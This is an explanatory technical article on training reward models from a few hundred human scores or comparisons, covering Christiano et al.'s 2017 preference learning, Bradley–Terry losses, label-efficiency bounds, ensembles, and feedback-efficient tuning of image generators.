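# Learning a reward model online from a small budget of human feedback

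## The feedback loop and its first deep-learning version

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and adjusts to increase that number. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. For many tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip or producing a picture that suits one person's taste, nobody knows how to write that rule, even though almost anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes the reward from people's judgments instead.

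The policy is the system that produces outputs, called samples. It may be a robot controller, an image generator or a language model. A label is one human judgment. The reward model is a second network that learns from the labels to predict how good a sample is, and it supplies the reward for samples that no person judges. Papers also call it a surrogate or proxy reward. Learning is "online" when labelling and training go on together, so that new labels keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes. This is difficult when only a few hundred labels are available.

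### Why a person cannot score everything

In principle, a person could replace the reward function and score every action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is usually impractical because it takes too much work, training has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play Atari video games for 50 million time steps each, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Someone working a 40-hour week would need about 23 weeks to watch one training run, even without pausing to judge it.

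A reward model gets round this by generalising from the few samples that a person has judged. It can then score the rest quickly and at almost no cost. Kaufmann and colleagues note that using separate networks for the reward model and the policy also has practical advantages, because engineers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own. However, the reward model is sometimes wrong, and the policy also trains on its mistakes.

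### One round, step by step

Suppose a user wants an image generator to suit their own taste. The user scores images from 1 to 10 and will give 400 scores in total. That total is the feedback budget, the fixed number of labels (or hours of human time) available for the whole project. Training divides it into 20 rounds of 20 scores. One round goes like this:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, many more than the user will see. These are on-policy samples, meaning that the current version of the policy made them and not an earlier one.
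2. A selection rule picks 20 images to show. The simplest rule picks at random. A common alternative uses an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same task, and shows the user the images on which the ensemble members disagree most. Their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.
3. The user scores the 20 images.
4. The reward model trains on the scores collected so far: 20 after the first round, 200 after the tenth, 400 at the end. It can begin from the previous round's weights (a warm start) or from fresh random ones.
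5. The policy trains against the updated reward model. The generator makes new images, the reward model scores them, and the generator's weights shift towards whatever scores well. The user does nothing during this step.

The next round then starts with a changed generator. Kaufmann and colleagues present essentially the same cycle in their generic algorithm, but group the steps into a reward-learning phase and a policy-training phase.

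This arrangement causes two problems. The reward model is weakest at the first policy update, when it has been trained on only 20 scores. And because step 5 changes what step 1 produces, the reward model always scores images somewhat unlike the ones it was trained on.

At five seconds a score, the user needs about 33 minutes to give all the scores in the budget. The example is close to real experiments. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) describes tuning an image generator in repeated rounds, with a learned reward model and a limited number of queries, although a computed aesthetic score took the place of the user.

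### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Labels come in two main forms. A score rates a single sample, as in the example. A comparison records which of two samples the person prefers.

Scores have no built-in reference point, so the user has to remember what a 7 meant twenty minutes ago. Kaufmann and colleagues count this demand for consistency as the main burden of judging samples one at a time. In a comparison, the samples serve as reference points for each other, but each label conveys relatively little information. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on comparisons as common practice for language models. Image services such as Midjourney can collect comparisons as a by-product, because they show several pictures for each request and can record which one the customer picks.

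Christiano and colleagues used a simulated judge to test whether the form of the label matters even when the judge is perfectly consistent. They trained the reward model on either comparisons between clips or the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes the totals hard to fit. Neither form was consistently better on Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range. The running example seems closer to the Atari case because its scale from 1 to 10 is also bounded, although its human ratings are less consistent than the simulated judge's.

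Fitting a reward model to scores is straightforward: it outputs a number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the user's. Comparisons need one more piece, a rule linking two rewards to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. In symbols, with r(A) for the reward of A:

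P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. If the model scored the preferred sample 2 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scored that sample 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the correction.

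Lambert points out that the predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would leave every prediction the same, so a reward model that learns from comparisons has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled its output before passing it to the policy. To compare two video clips, they added up the predicted rewards of all the steps in each clip and put the two sums into the formula.

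People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but the formula gives errors almost no probability when the gap in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice at or below 95%.

Scores can be turned into comparisons (an image scored 9 beats one scored 6). Twenty scores yield up to 190 such pairs, but the pairs add no information beyond the scores themselves.

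### Christiano and colleagues, 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from preferences to two groups that introduced the idea independently in 2011, before it was combined with deep learning. Some early systems handled tasks with only four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They ran three processes asynchronously, meaning that none waited for the others. In the first, the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward. The second took pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third fitted the reward model to the person's comparisons. The image example used the same loop, but its processes took turns in rounds.

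Each clip lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. The person could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system dropped the pair. Most judges were contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and an instruction to pick the clip in which better things happen. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Shortening the clips further did not help. The reward model learned much less per label from single frames, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

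The reward models were small. Those for the robots had two layers of 64 units each; those for Atari had four convolutional layers (the standard kind for images) with 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units. The team averaged the predictions of an ensemble, normally of three models, to get the reward, and used the disagreement among those predictions to choose which clips to show. They also collected labels throughout training, and found that a reward model trained only on labels from the start did badly.

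To measure success, the researchers chose tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the policy, and used it only for evaluation. They also blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They then compared human labels with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and with labels from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop or a four-legged one walk. With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward, though learning was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged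 "Ant", where human labels did clearly better. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

Atari was harder. The human judges gave 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, simulated labels got near that level more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never did, although the policies improved a lot. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. With human labels, the Qbert policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than running the standard algorithm on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress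 towards overtaking, whereas random exploration seldom got past another car.

The human experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time per task. The paper reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. For Atari, each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.55%.

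Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the curves beside it average three or five runs. One of the researchers, not a contractor, labelled two of the robot tasks. The broad finding is solid, but small differences between human and simulated labels on any one game mean little.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. For these behaviours, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and they showed success through video because there was no true reward to measure.

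Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That makes sense for hired contractors, but less so for a single user who loses patience after labelling 400 images.

The online design has since worked well with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as comparisons arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched an offline procedure that used 200,000. Their reward model also represented its own uncertainty, and they used a selection rule based on that uncertainty, so the gain can't all be attributed to online updating. A budget of 20,000 labels is also fifty times the budget in the image example.

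### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation. A reward model overfits when it fits the labels already collected at the expense of accuracy on new samples. Overoptimisation happens when training the policy keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped rising or started to fall.

Measuring the second problem with real people requires someone to keep judging samples long after training has stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a gold reward, a known reward or larger reward model that stands in for the human, as the simulated judge of 2017 did. The gold reward was a language model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The gold reward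 rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. With more labels, gold rewards were higher and diverged less from the smaller models' scores.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how the achievable improvement depends on the number of labelled comparisons. The improvement grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the policy's distance from its starting point, whichever is smaller. The distance is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A small set of labels therefore supports only a limited amount of policy training, and training further risks overoptimisation. Because the dependence on labels is logarithmic, though, a small budget limits improvement less than one might expect. Ignoring constants,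 going from 400 comparisons to 40,000 raises the limit by only about a third.

That ceiling assumes that the reward model learns as much as it can from its labels, and with very few labels it may learn almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely did better than chance, whatever their size. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough, most likely because the true rewards were simple functions of positions and speeds, whereas one person's taste in images is probably more complex.

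## Fitting a small reward network to a few hundred labels

Whether a few hundred labels are enough depends largely on how many unknowns they must determine. It also depends on the loss function, the measure of mismatch between predictions and labels that training reduces.

### Squared error on scores

When the user gives scores, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = average of (r(x) − y)²

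Here y is the user's score for image x, and r(x) is the reward model's prediction. The formula treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9 and assumes the user means the same thing by a 7 from the first image to the last.

Suppose instead that the user becomes stricter by a tenth of a point each round. An image that earned a 7 in the first round would earn about a 5 in the twentieth. The later images also look different because the generator has changed, so the network can reduce its loss by treating whatever sets them apart as a fault, and the policy then learns to avoid its own improvements. Some drift seems likely, because people tend to judge against what they have come to expect. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an earlier method, COACH, which accounts for this by interpreting feedback relative to the current policy.

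One remedy is to fit differences between scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, suppose that each score is the sum of a reward that the model can learn, some noise, and an arbitrary shift that affects all answers to the same prompt equally. Subtracting one score from another under the same prompt cancels the shift, so they train on

loss = average of ((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) − (y₁ − y₂))²

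Each round of scoring could serve as a prompt, which would cancel drift between rounds. This is only an analogy, since the theorems assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution. Using every pair within a round gives the same fit as adding a free offset for each round, so the method takes almost no extra computation. But subtracting the round's average from the scores and not from the network's predictions would erase any real improvement between rounds.

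The difference between two noisy scores has twice the noise variance of one score, and fitting to differences ignores any information in the absolute scores. In a simulation with 200 contexts and eight actions in each, Lee and colleagues found that plain squared error chose better actions when there was no shift, but differencing did better once the shift was large enough. They also trained linear scorers on a language model's answers to 800 prompts. Differencing was clearly better with 64 or more labelled answers per prompt, or at least 51,200 labels in total. With a budget of 400 labels, the case for differencing depends on whether the user's scale shifts, which can be checked by repeating a few images.

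### Ordinal regression on ratings

Ordinal regression drops the assumption of equal steps. It turns a rating from 1 to 10 into nine yes-or-no questions: is the rating above 1, above 2, and so on up to 9? For each threshold k, the network outputs a probability P(y > k). The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the nine correct answers. The reward is then the expected rating:

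R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + … + P(y > 9)

On a four-point scale, for example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.7. This sum treats the steps between ratings as equal, because it counts each threshold as one point, but the fitting uses only the order of the ratings.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to train reward models without any preference pairs. A language model read a public collection of chatbot conversations and inferred, mostly from each user's next message, how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. This produced 186,000 examples labelled on a four-level scale. The resulting reward model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. It was also better than Bradley–Terry reward models at telling liked from disliked answers across different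 conversations, where a consistent scale matters most.

It's hard to tell how much of this came from the loss, because the rival models had different training data. Peng and colleagues also labelled the test conversations with much the same procedure as their training set, which probably favoured their model. Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. Their larger model scored 86% on RewardBench, compared with 95% for the best rival, but it led on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length distort a reward model's scores.

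With 400 ratings, the extreme thresholds are hard to learn. If the user gives only four images a 10, the network has four positive examples of "above 9". A small network can avoid this problem by computing a single score for each image and learning nine cut points on that score, which adds only nine parameters. Drift is still a problem because all the cut points shift when the user becomes stricter.

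### Cross-entropy on comparisons

Comparisons are fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, which textbooks call the cross-entropy. The user judges both images at the same moment and by the same standard, so gradual changes in strictness do no harm, though a change in taste still would. For ties, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between the two clips, which pulls the clips' predicted rewards together.

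The comparisons don't settle the reward's scale. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and with few labels the spread of the rewards is often arbitrary too. Suppose the reward model already orders a pair correctly, with a gap of 2 between the rewards and a loss of 0.13. Doubling all the rewards makes the gap 4 and cuts the loss to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about the user. If the network orders every labelled pair correctly, which a flexible network can often do with a few hundred, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps. The spread then depends mostly on how long training lasted and how strongly the engineers penalised large weights. Contradictory labels would limit the spread, since larger gaps increase the loss on each wrong prediction, but a flexible network can often fit those labels too.

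Policy training usually balances the reward against something else, such as a bonus for exploring, so doubling the size of the rewards shifts that balance. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predictions to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Rescaling keeps the scale of the rewards steady for the policy, but it can't recover how strongly the person felt, because a nearly indifferent user and a passionate one would end up with rewards of the same spread.

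### Scores against comparisons

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3. Even so, comparisons worked much better than scores on the simulated robots in the 2017 tests, and neither was consistently better on Atari. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them. The tests didn't measure this advantage, because the simulated judge always gave consistent answers.

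Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, again with simulated feedback. They trained reward models on six kinds of label in ten control tasks, using 10,000 examples of most kinds. They made the ratings by dividing the range of true rewards into ten equal bins, and they left nearly tied pairs out of the comparisons. Other kinds of label matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Adding noise reduced accuracy more for ratings and comparisons than for labels describing whole groups of similar situations.

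These experiments give little reason to convert scores on a bounded scale, such as 1 to 10, into comparisons by default. Comparisons look better for a user who can't score consistently. Neither study tested this choice with a person and a budget of 400 labels, so these judgements are by analogy.

### How many unknowns 400 labels can settle

The robot reward model of 2017 had two layers of 64 units. With an assumed 20 inputs, its parameters add up as follows:

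(20 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 5,569

The reward network has about eight parameters for each of the 700 labels. In a linear model with that ratio, infinitely many parameter settings would fit the data perfectly, so the labels could not determine which one was right.

Linear models are also where the theory is clearest. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on the error of a reward model that adds up d weighted features and learns the weights from n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

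error ≤ (C/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The "error" is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward gap, taken over the pairs that the user actually compared.

Dropping the constants and the δ term gives the rule of thumb √(d/n). The columns below correspond to 1, 5 and 20 rounds of the running example, if each round collected 20 comparisons instead of 20 scores.

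| Features (d) | 20 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 1.79 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 5.06 | 2.26 | 1.13 |

If two images' true rewards differ by 1, the user prefers the better one 73% of the time. With an error of 0.14, the reward model would predict between 70% and 76%. An error of 1.13 is larger than the gap between the two rewards, so the model could easily score the worse image higher. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so reaching an error of 0.14 with 512 features would take 25,600 comparisons.

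The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of features that the designer knows in advance and keeps fixed, such as the outputs of a frozen pretrained network. Each feature vector must have length at most L and the weight vector length at most B, and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound depends on 1/γ = 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), so raising LB from 1 to 3 makes it more than four times as large. It grows because when two rewards are far apart, the label is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the gap. The table is therefore useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting the error of any one of them.

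A small error on labelled pairs also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options where a policy that picks the highest predicted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A policy that lowers the predicted reward of options with little data does well on the same problem.

### Why neural networks can do better than the count suggests

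The 2017 reward model learned from 700 labels despite having 5,569 parameters, partly because the function it had to learn was simple. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that all the true robot rewards were second-degree polynomials of the input features. With 20 inputs, such a polynomial has 231 coefficients, about one for every three labels. The researchers could have fitted the polynomial directly, but chose a network so that the same design would also work for behaviours like the backflip.

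The number of parameters is also a poor measure of a network's flexibility, because early stopping and penalties on large weights rule out most of the functions the network could represent. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) obtained useful rewards for a walking robot from only 100 comparisons, using networks that would each have more than 70,000 parameters if they took 20 inputs.

The data may vary in fewer ways than the number of features suggests. The bound that Lee and colleagues prove for differencing counts only the directions in which answers to the same prompt differ. If every image in the example comes from the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk", any feature that merely detects lighthouses has the same value for nearly all of them and needs no label, so the effective number of features could be far below 512.

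A policy can do well with imperfect rewards as long as the better option usually gets the higher reward. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formalizes this with a margin condition, which limits how many comparisons are close to 50-50. Its guarantees are tighter when preferences are clearer. Consistent with this, policies trained by Metz and colleagues on a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward. On the four-legged Ant, however, the correlation was high and the policies were mediocre. So even a good correlation on a test set is weak evidence that a reward model will train a good policy.

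### Ensembles on resampled labels

Two equally reasonable fits to so few labels can disagree, and an ensemble makes use of that disagreement. Christiano and colleagues gave each member its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the full set. With 400 labels, a member gets about 253 different ones, some of them several times, and misses the other 147. The missing share is close to 1/e, or 37%, which is also the fraction they held out to check each member.

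They then normalised each member's rewards separately before averaging. Without that step, the member whose rewards had the largest spread would dominate the average, even though that spread reflects only the arbitrary scale described above. Averaging cancels some of the errors that arise by chance, and the members' disagreement can also guide which samples the person sees next.

It is unclear how much the averaging helped, because the team's test of a single network also changed how clips were chosen. They had to pick clips at random, since disagreement can't be measured with only one network. Resampling also withholds more than a third of an already small set of labels from each network. A common alternative is to train every network on all the labels and rely on different random starting weights to make them differ. With either method, the networks share the same architecture and learn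 from much the same labels, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

### Allowing for wrong answers

The 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues built in matters most when a user presses the wrong key on an easy pair. Suppose the reward model scores image A 8 higher than image B, and the user presses the key for B by accident. Without the allowance, the loss for that one label is 8, about as much as the total for 60 correct predictions with a gap of 2. To reduce that loss, training will distort the rewards of both images and of everything that resembles them.

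With the allowance, the prediction changes from the Bradley–Terry probability P to

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

The accidental label now adds 2.99 to the loss instead of 8, and no label can add more than 3. Its gradient also nearly vanishes when the gap is this large, so the label has almost no effect on training. Because half of all random answers are right by luck, the assumption amounts to about 20 wrong answers in 400.

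The 10% error rate was a guess, and the team's component tests did not include a run without it. It may be too high for one careful user, in which case training would dismiss some surprising but genuine preferences, which are often the most informative labels. Scores also need protection from mistakes. If the user types 1 instead of 9, the squared error can reach 64, whereas an ordinary disagreement of one point gives 1. Switching to the absolute error for large misses reduces the effect of such mistakes.

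### Getting more training examples from each label

Augmentation creates extra examples by altering a sample in ways that should leave the person's judgment unchanged. Park and colleagues took a random section of each robot clip in a pair, made both sections the same length, and kept the original label. The lengths have to match because the reward model adds up rewards over time, so a longer clip would have more rewards to add. Cropping the clips this way improved learning, as did multiplying the robot's state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but adding random noise to the state made learning worse.

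Each alteration is safe only if the user doesn't care about what it changes. Mirroring a picture seldom changes whether someone likes it, but cropping can spoil the composition, and shifting the colours may change what the user was scoring.

Park and colleagues also trained the reward model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions of the winner in pairs that nobody had judged. They used a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeded 99% (99.9% on some tasks), and each training batch had four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. With pseudo-labels and cropping, they matched training on the true reward after 400 comparisons in a task where a robot arm opens a window. PEBBLE, the method they built on, needed 2,500. On the walking robot, the benefit was greatest with only 50 or 100 labels.

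Pseudo-labels contain no new information about the person. They make the reward model more confident in distinctions it already draws, which helps when those distinctions are right and entrenches them when they are wrong. The results came from a scripted judge that never made a mistake, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. The confidence threshold is also partly arbitrary, because 99% confidence requires a reward gap of 4.6 and comparisons don't fully determine the size of such gaps. The allowance for random answers caps every prediction at 95%, so a program that uses both methods has to compute its confidence before applying the allowance, or no pair will pass the threshold.

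Counting pairs can also overstate how much data rankings provide. A user who ranks four images supplies six pairs, but those pairs are not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for such pairs that shrinks with the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. They also show that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently than splitting it into pairs.

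The gain can be larger if the person adds an explanation. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a system that repairs a flawed reward function. The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and indicates what was wrong, such as too many lane changes. The program holds the features in that explanation fixed and randomises everything else to produce 10,000 training examples from one mark. These examples do contain new information, because the explanation rules out every feature the user did not mention as a cause.

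In a small grid world and a stock-ordering task, ITERS needed an average of three or four marked examples. Highway driving needed about 123, because a car can weave between lanes in many more ways than a shop can order too often. Gajcin and colleagues used a simulated user whose explanations were always correct. If a real person blamed the wrong feature, that one mistake would create 10,000 misleading examples.

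## Using pretrained image models so that few scores suffice

Reusing what other networks have learned also reduces the number of labels needed. A reward model that starts from raw pixels has to learn to detect edges, objects and lighting before it can learn one user's taste, and 400 scores are far too few for that. Networks trained on millions of pictures for other purposes already detect most of these.

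### A small head on frozen features

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that describe its content and style. If engineers freeze CLIP, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged, the reward model only needs a small "head" that turns the embedding into a score. The simplest head is a weighted sum:

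r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_d φ_d(x)

Here φ(x) is the embedding of image x, and only the weights w are learned from the user's scores. An embedding of 512 numbers needs 512 weights, whereas ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million. Retraining also takes almost no computation, because CLIP processes each image once and a standard formula then gives the best weights.

The LAION Aesthetics Predictor is a well-known model of this kind. It puts a small head on CLIP embeddings and was trained on more than 400,000 ratings. A head for one user might have only 400 scores, which can't determine 512 weights on their own. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it favours small weights that fit the scores. Engineers can also keep only the 20 or so directions in which the generator's images vary most, which they can find without labels by generating as many images as they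 need. By the √(d/n) rule of thumb for comparisons, going from 512 features to 20 would cut the error at 400 labels from 1.13 to 0.22. This only helps if the user's taste depends mostly on those 20 directions.

Training all of a pretrained network's layers can work better than freezing most of them. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects. They found that training all the layers worked better than training only the final ones, using as few as 60 labelled images per network. They were looking for faults such as watermarks, which such a network has probably learned to ignore. Taste in colour and style may be closer to what CLIP already represents, so a frozen CLIP seems a sensible default for the running example.

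### What a pretrained generator contributes

The generators in this section are mostly diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Because it learned from real pictures, it rarely produces static or nonsense, and the reward model only has to be accurate on images the generator might make. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls these images the feasible space. It is a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, and a fixed prompt narrows it further.

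The generator must already make what the user wants at least some of the time. If one image in a thousand is good, a random sample of 400 will give the reward model no good examples to learn from about two-thirds of the time. The generator must also keep producing images similar to those it made at the start, or a few scores will no longer be enough. Not retraining the generator is one way to ensure this.

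### Steering a frozen generator with minutes of feedback

Yoon and colleagues left the generator's weights alone and used a small reward model to steer it away from images with a particular fault. They call this censoring. The researchers did the labelling themselves, by looking at a grid of generated images and clicking on the bad ones. The reward model learned the probability r(x) that image x is good, and the goal was to sample images in proportion to

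p(x) × r(x)

where p(x) is the original generator's probability of making x. Suppose that the generator makes two bad images for every good one, and that r is 0.9 for good images and 0.1 for bad ones. The new odds are 2 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, so the share of bad images falls from 67% to 18%.

At each denoising step, the program computes which small change to the image would raise log r(x) fastest and nudges the image that way. This is called guidance. A reward model trained on finished images is inaccurate on noisy ones, so in most of the experiments the program first estimated the finished image and applied the reward model to that estimate.

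| Images | Fault | Bad examples used | Labelling time | Bad images before | Bad images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s | A stroke through the 7 | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Churches | Stock-photo watermark | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Tench (a fish) | Human face | 30 | Up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Bedrooms | Visibly broken picture | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
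| "A photo of a human" | Unwanted text | 100 | Up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Most of the labelling time went into finding bad examples. For the bedrooms, the researchers had to label about 900 images to find 100 broken ones. To use the surplus good images, they trained an ensemble of five reward models, each on all the bad images and a different random sample of equally many good ones. They multiplied the five outputs, so an image scored well only if all five were high. On the churches, this left 1.36% of images with watermarks, compared with 3.02% for a single network trained on 30 bad and 30 good images. A single network trained on the 30 bad images and about 150 good ones did even worse, at 3.84%, although the extra good images helped on the handwritten 7s. Repeating some of the denoising steps brought the ensemble's figure for the churches down to the 0.76% in the table.

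The fish experiment tested whether it helps to label in rounds. The researchers labelled 20 images, steered the generator with the resulting reward model, then labelled 20 of the new images and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. The share of images with faces fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. When they instead took all 60 labelled images from the unsteered generator, 6.8% of images still had faces, about three times as many. Steering also did better than generating images and discarding those with low scores. With the first round's reward model, this filtering discarded more than 70% of the images, and about 30% of those it kept still had faces.

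These results are impressive for a few minutes' work, but the tasks were easier than learning someone's taste. Almost anyone would agree on whether a picture has a watermark, and the bedroom experiment had a written list of what counted as broken. The researchers judged the variety of the steered images only by eye. They also didn't try to make good images better, which a user who gives a 6 and hopes for a 9 would want.

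### Turning good and bad into graded rewards

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retrained the generator itself, the open image model Stable Diffusion, on live human judgments. For most tasks, an evaluator saw 64 images per round, marked each one good or bad, and then picked the best of the good ones. Eight rounds gave 512 labels. Each label took about half a second and each choice of a best image a few seconds more, so all the feedback took about five minutes.

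A good-or-bad label can't distinguish a nearly perfect image from one that barely passes, so HERO rewards images for their similarity to the best one. It trains a network that maps each image to an embedding, moving the embeddings of good images towards that of the best image and those of bad images away from it. The reward for an image is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the best image's, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The network's listed layer sizes add up to about 28 million weights, far more than the number of labels, yet it still produced a useful reward.

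On the prompt "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water", 91% of images met the success criteria with this reward, compared with 78% with a plain reward of 1 for good and 0 for bad. Measuring similarity without training the embedding gave 76%, but that version compared images with the average good image instead of the best one.

HERO's network scores only images that the evaluator has already judged. It makes each label more informative, but unlike the reward model in the running example, it still requires the evaluator to judge every image that the generator trains on.

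HERO also reuses starting noise. A diffusion model's starting noise strongly influences the finished image, so HERO saves the noise that produced each good image and starts the next round's images close to that noise. About half start near the noise of the best image, and the rest start near the noise of the good ones. This makes good images more common. The final system also uses the saved noise, so the success rates below reflect both a better generator and better starting points.

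Three evaluators each trained a separate copy of the generator for every task and judged the images. The table compares HERO's average success rates with those of the untuned generator and three other approaches. In the first, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt in more detail. In the second, DreamBooth retrained the generator on the evaluator's four favourite images. In the third, the researchers trained the generator without any new labels against PickScore, an existing reward model that learned from 584,000 preference pairs.

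| Prompt | Untuned | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 71% | 81% |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 91% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 38% | 99.5% |

The PickScore column matters most for someone with a small budget. Five minutes of one person's judgments worked better than a reward model built from more than half a million comparisons, because those judgments were about the task at hand. On the train-window prompt, PickScore made the generator worse. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest this is because most people prefer a landscape without a window frame. But rewriting that prompt achieved 94% with no labels, so it makes sense to try that before asking anyone for feedback.

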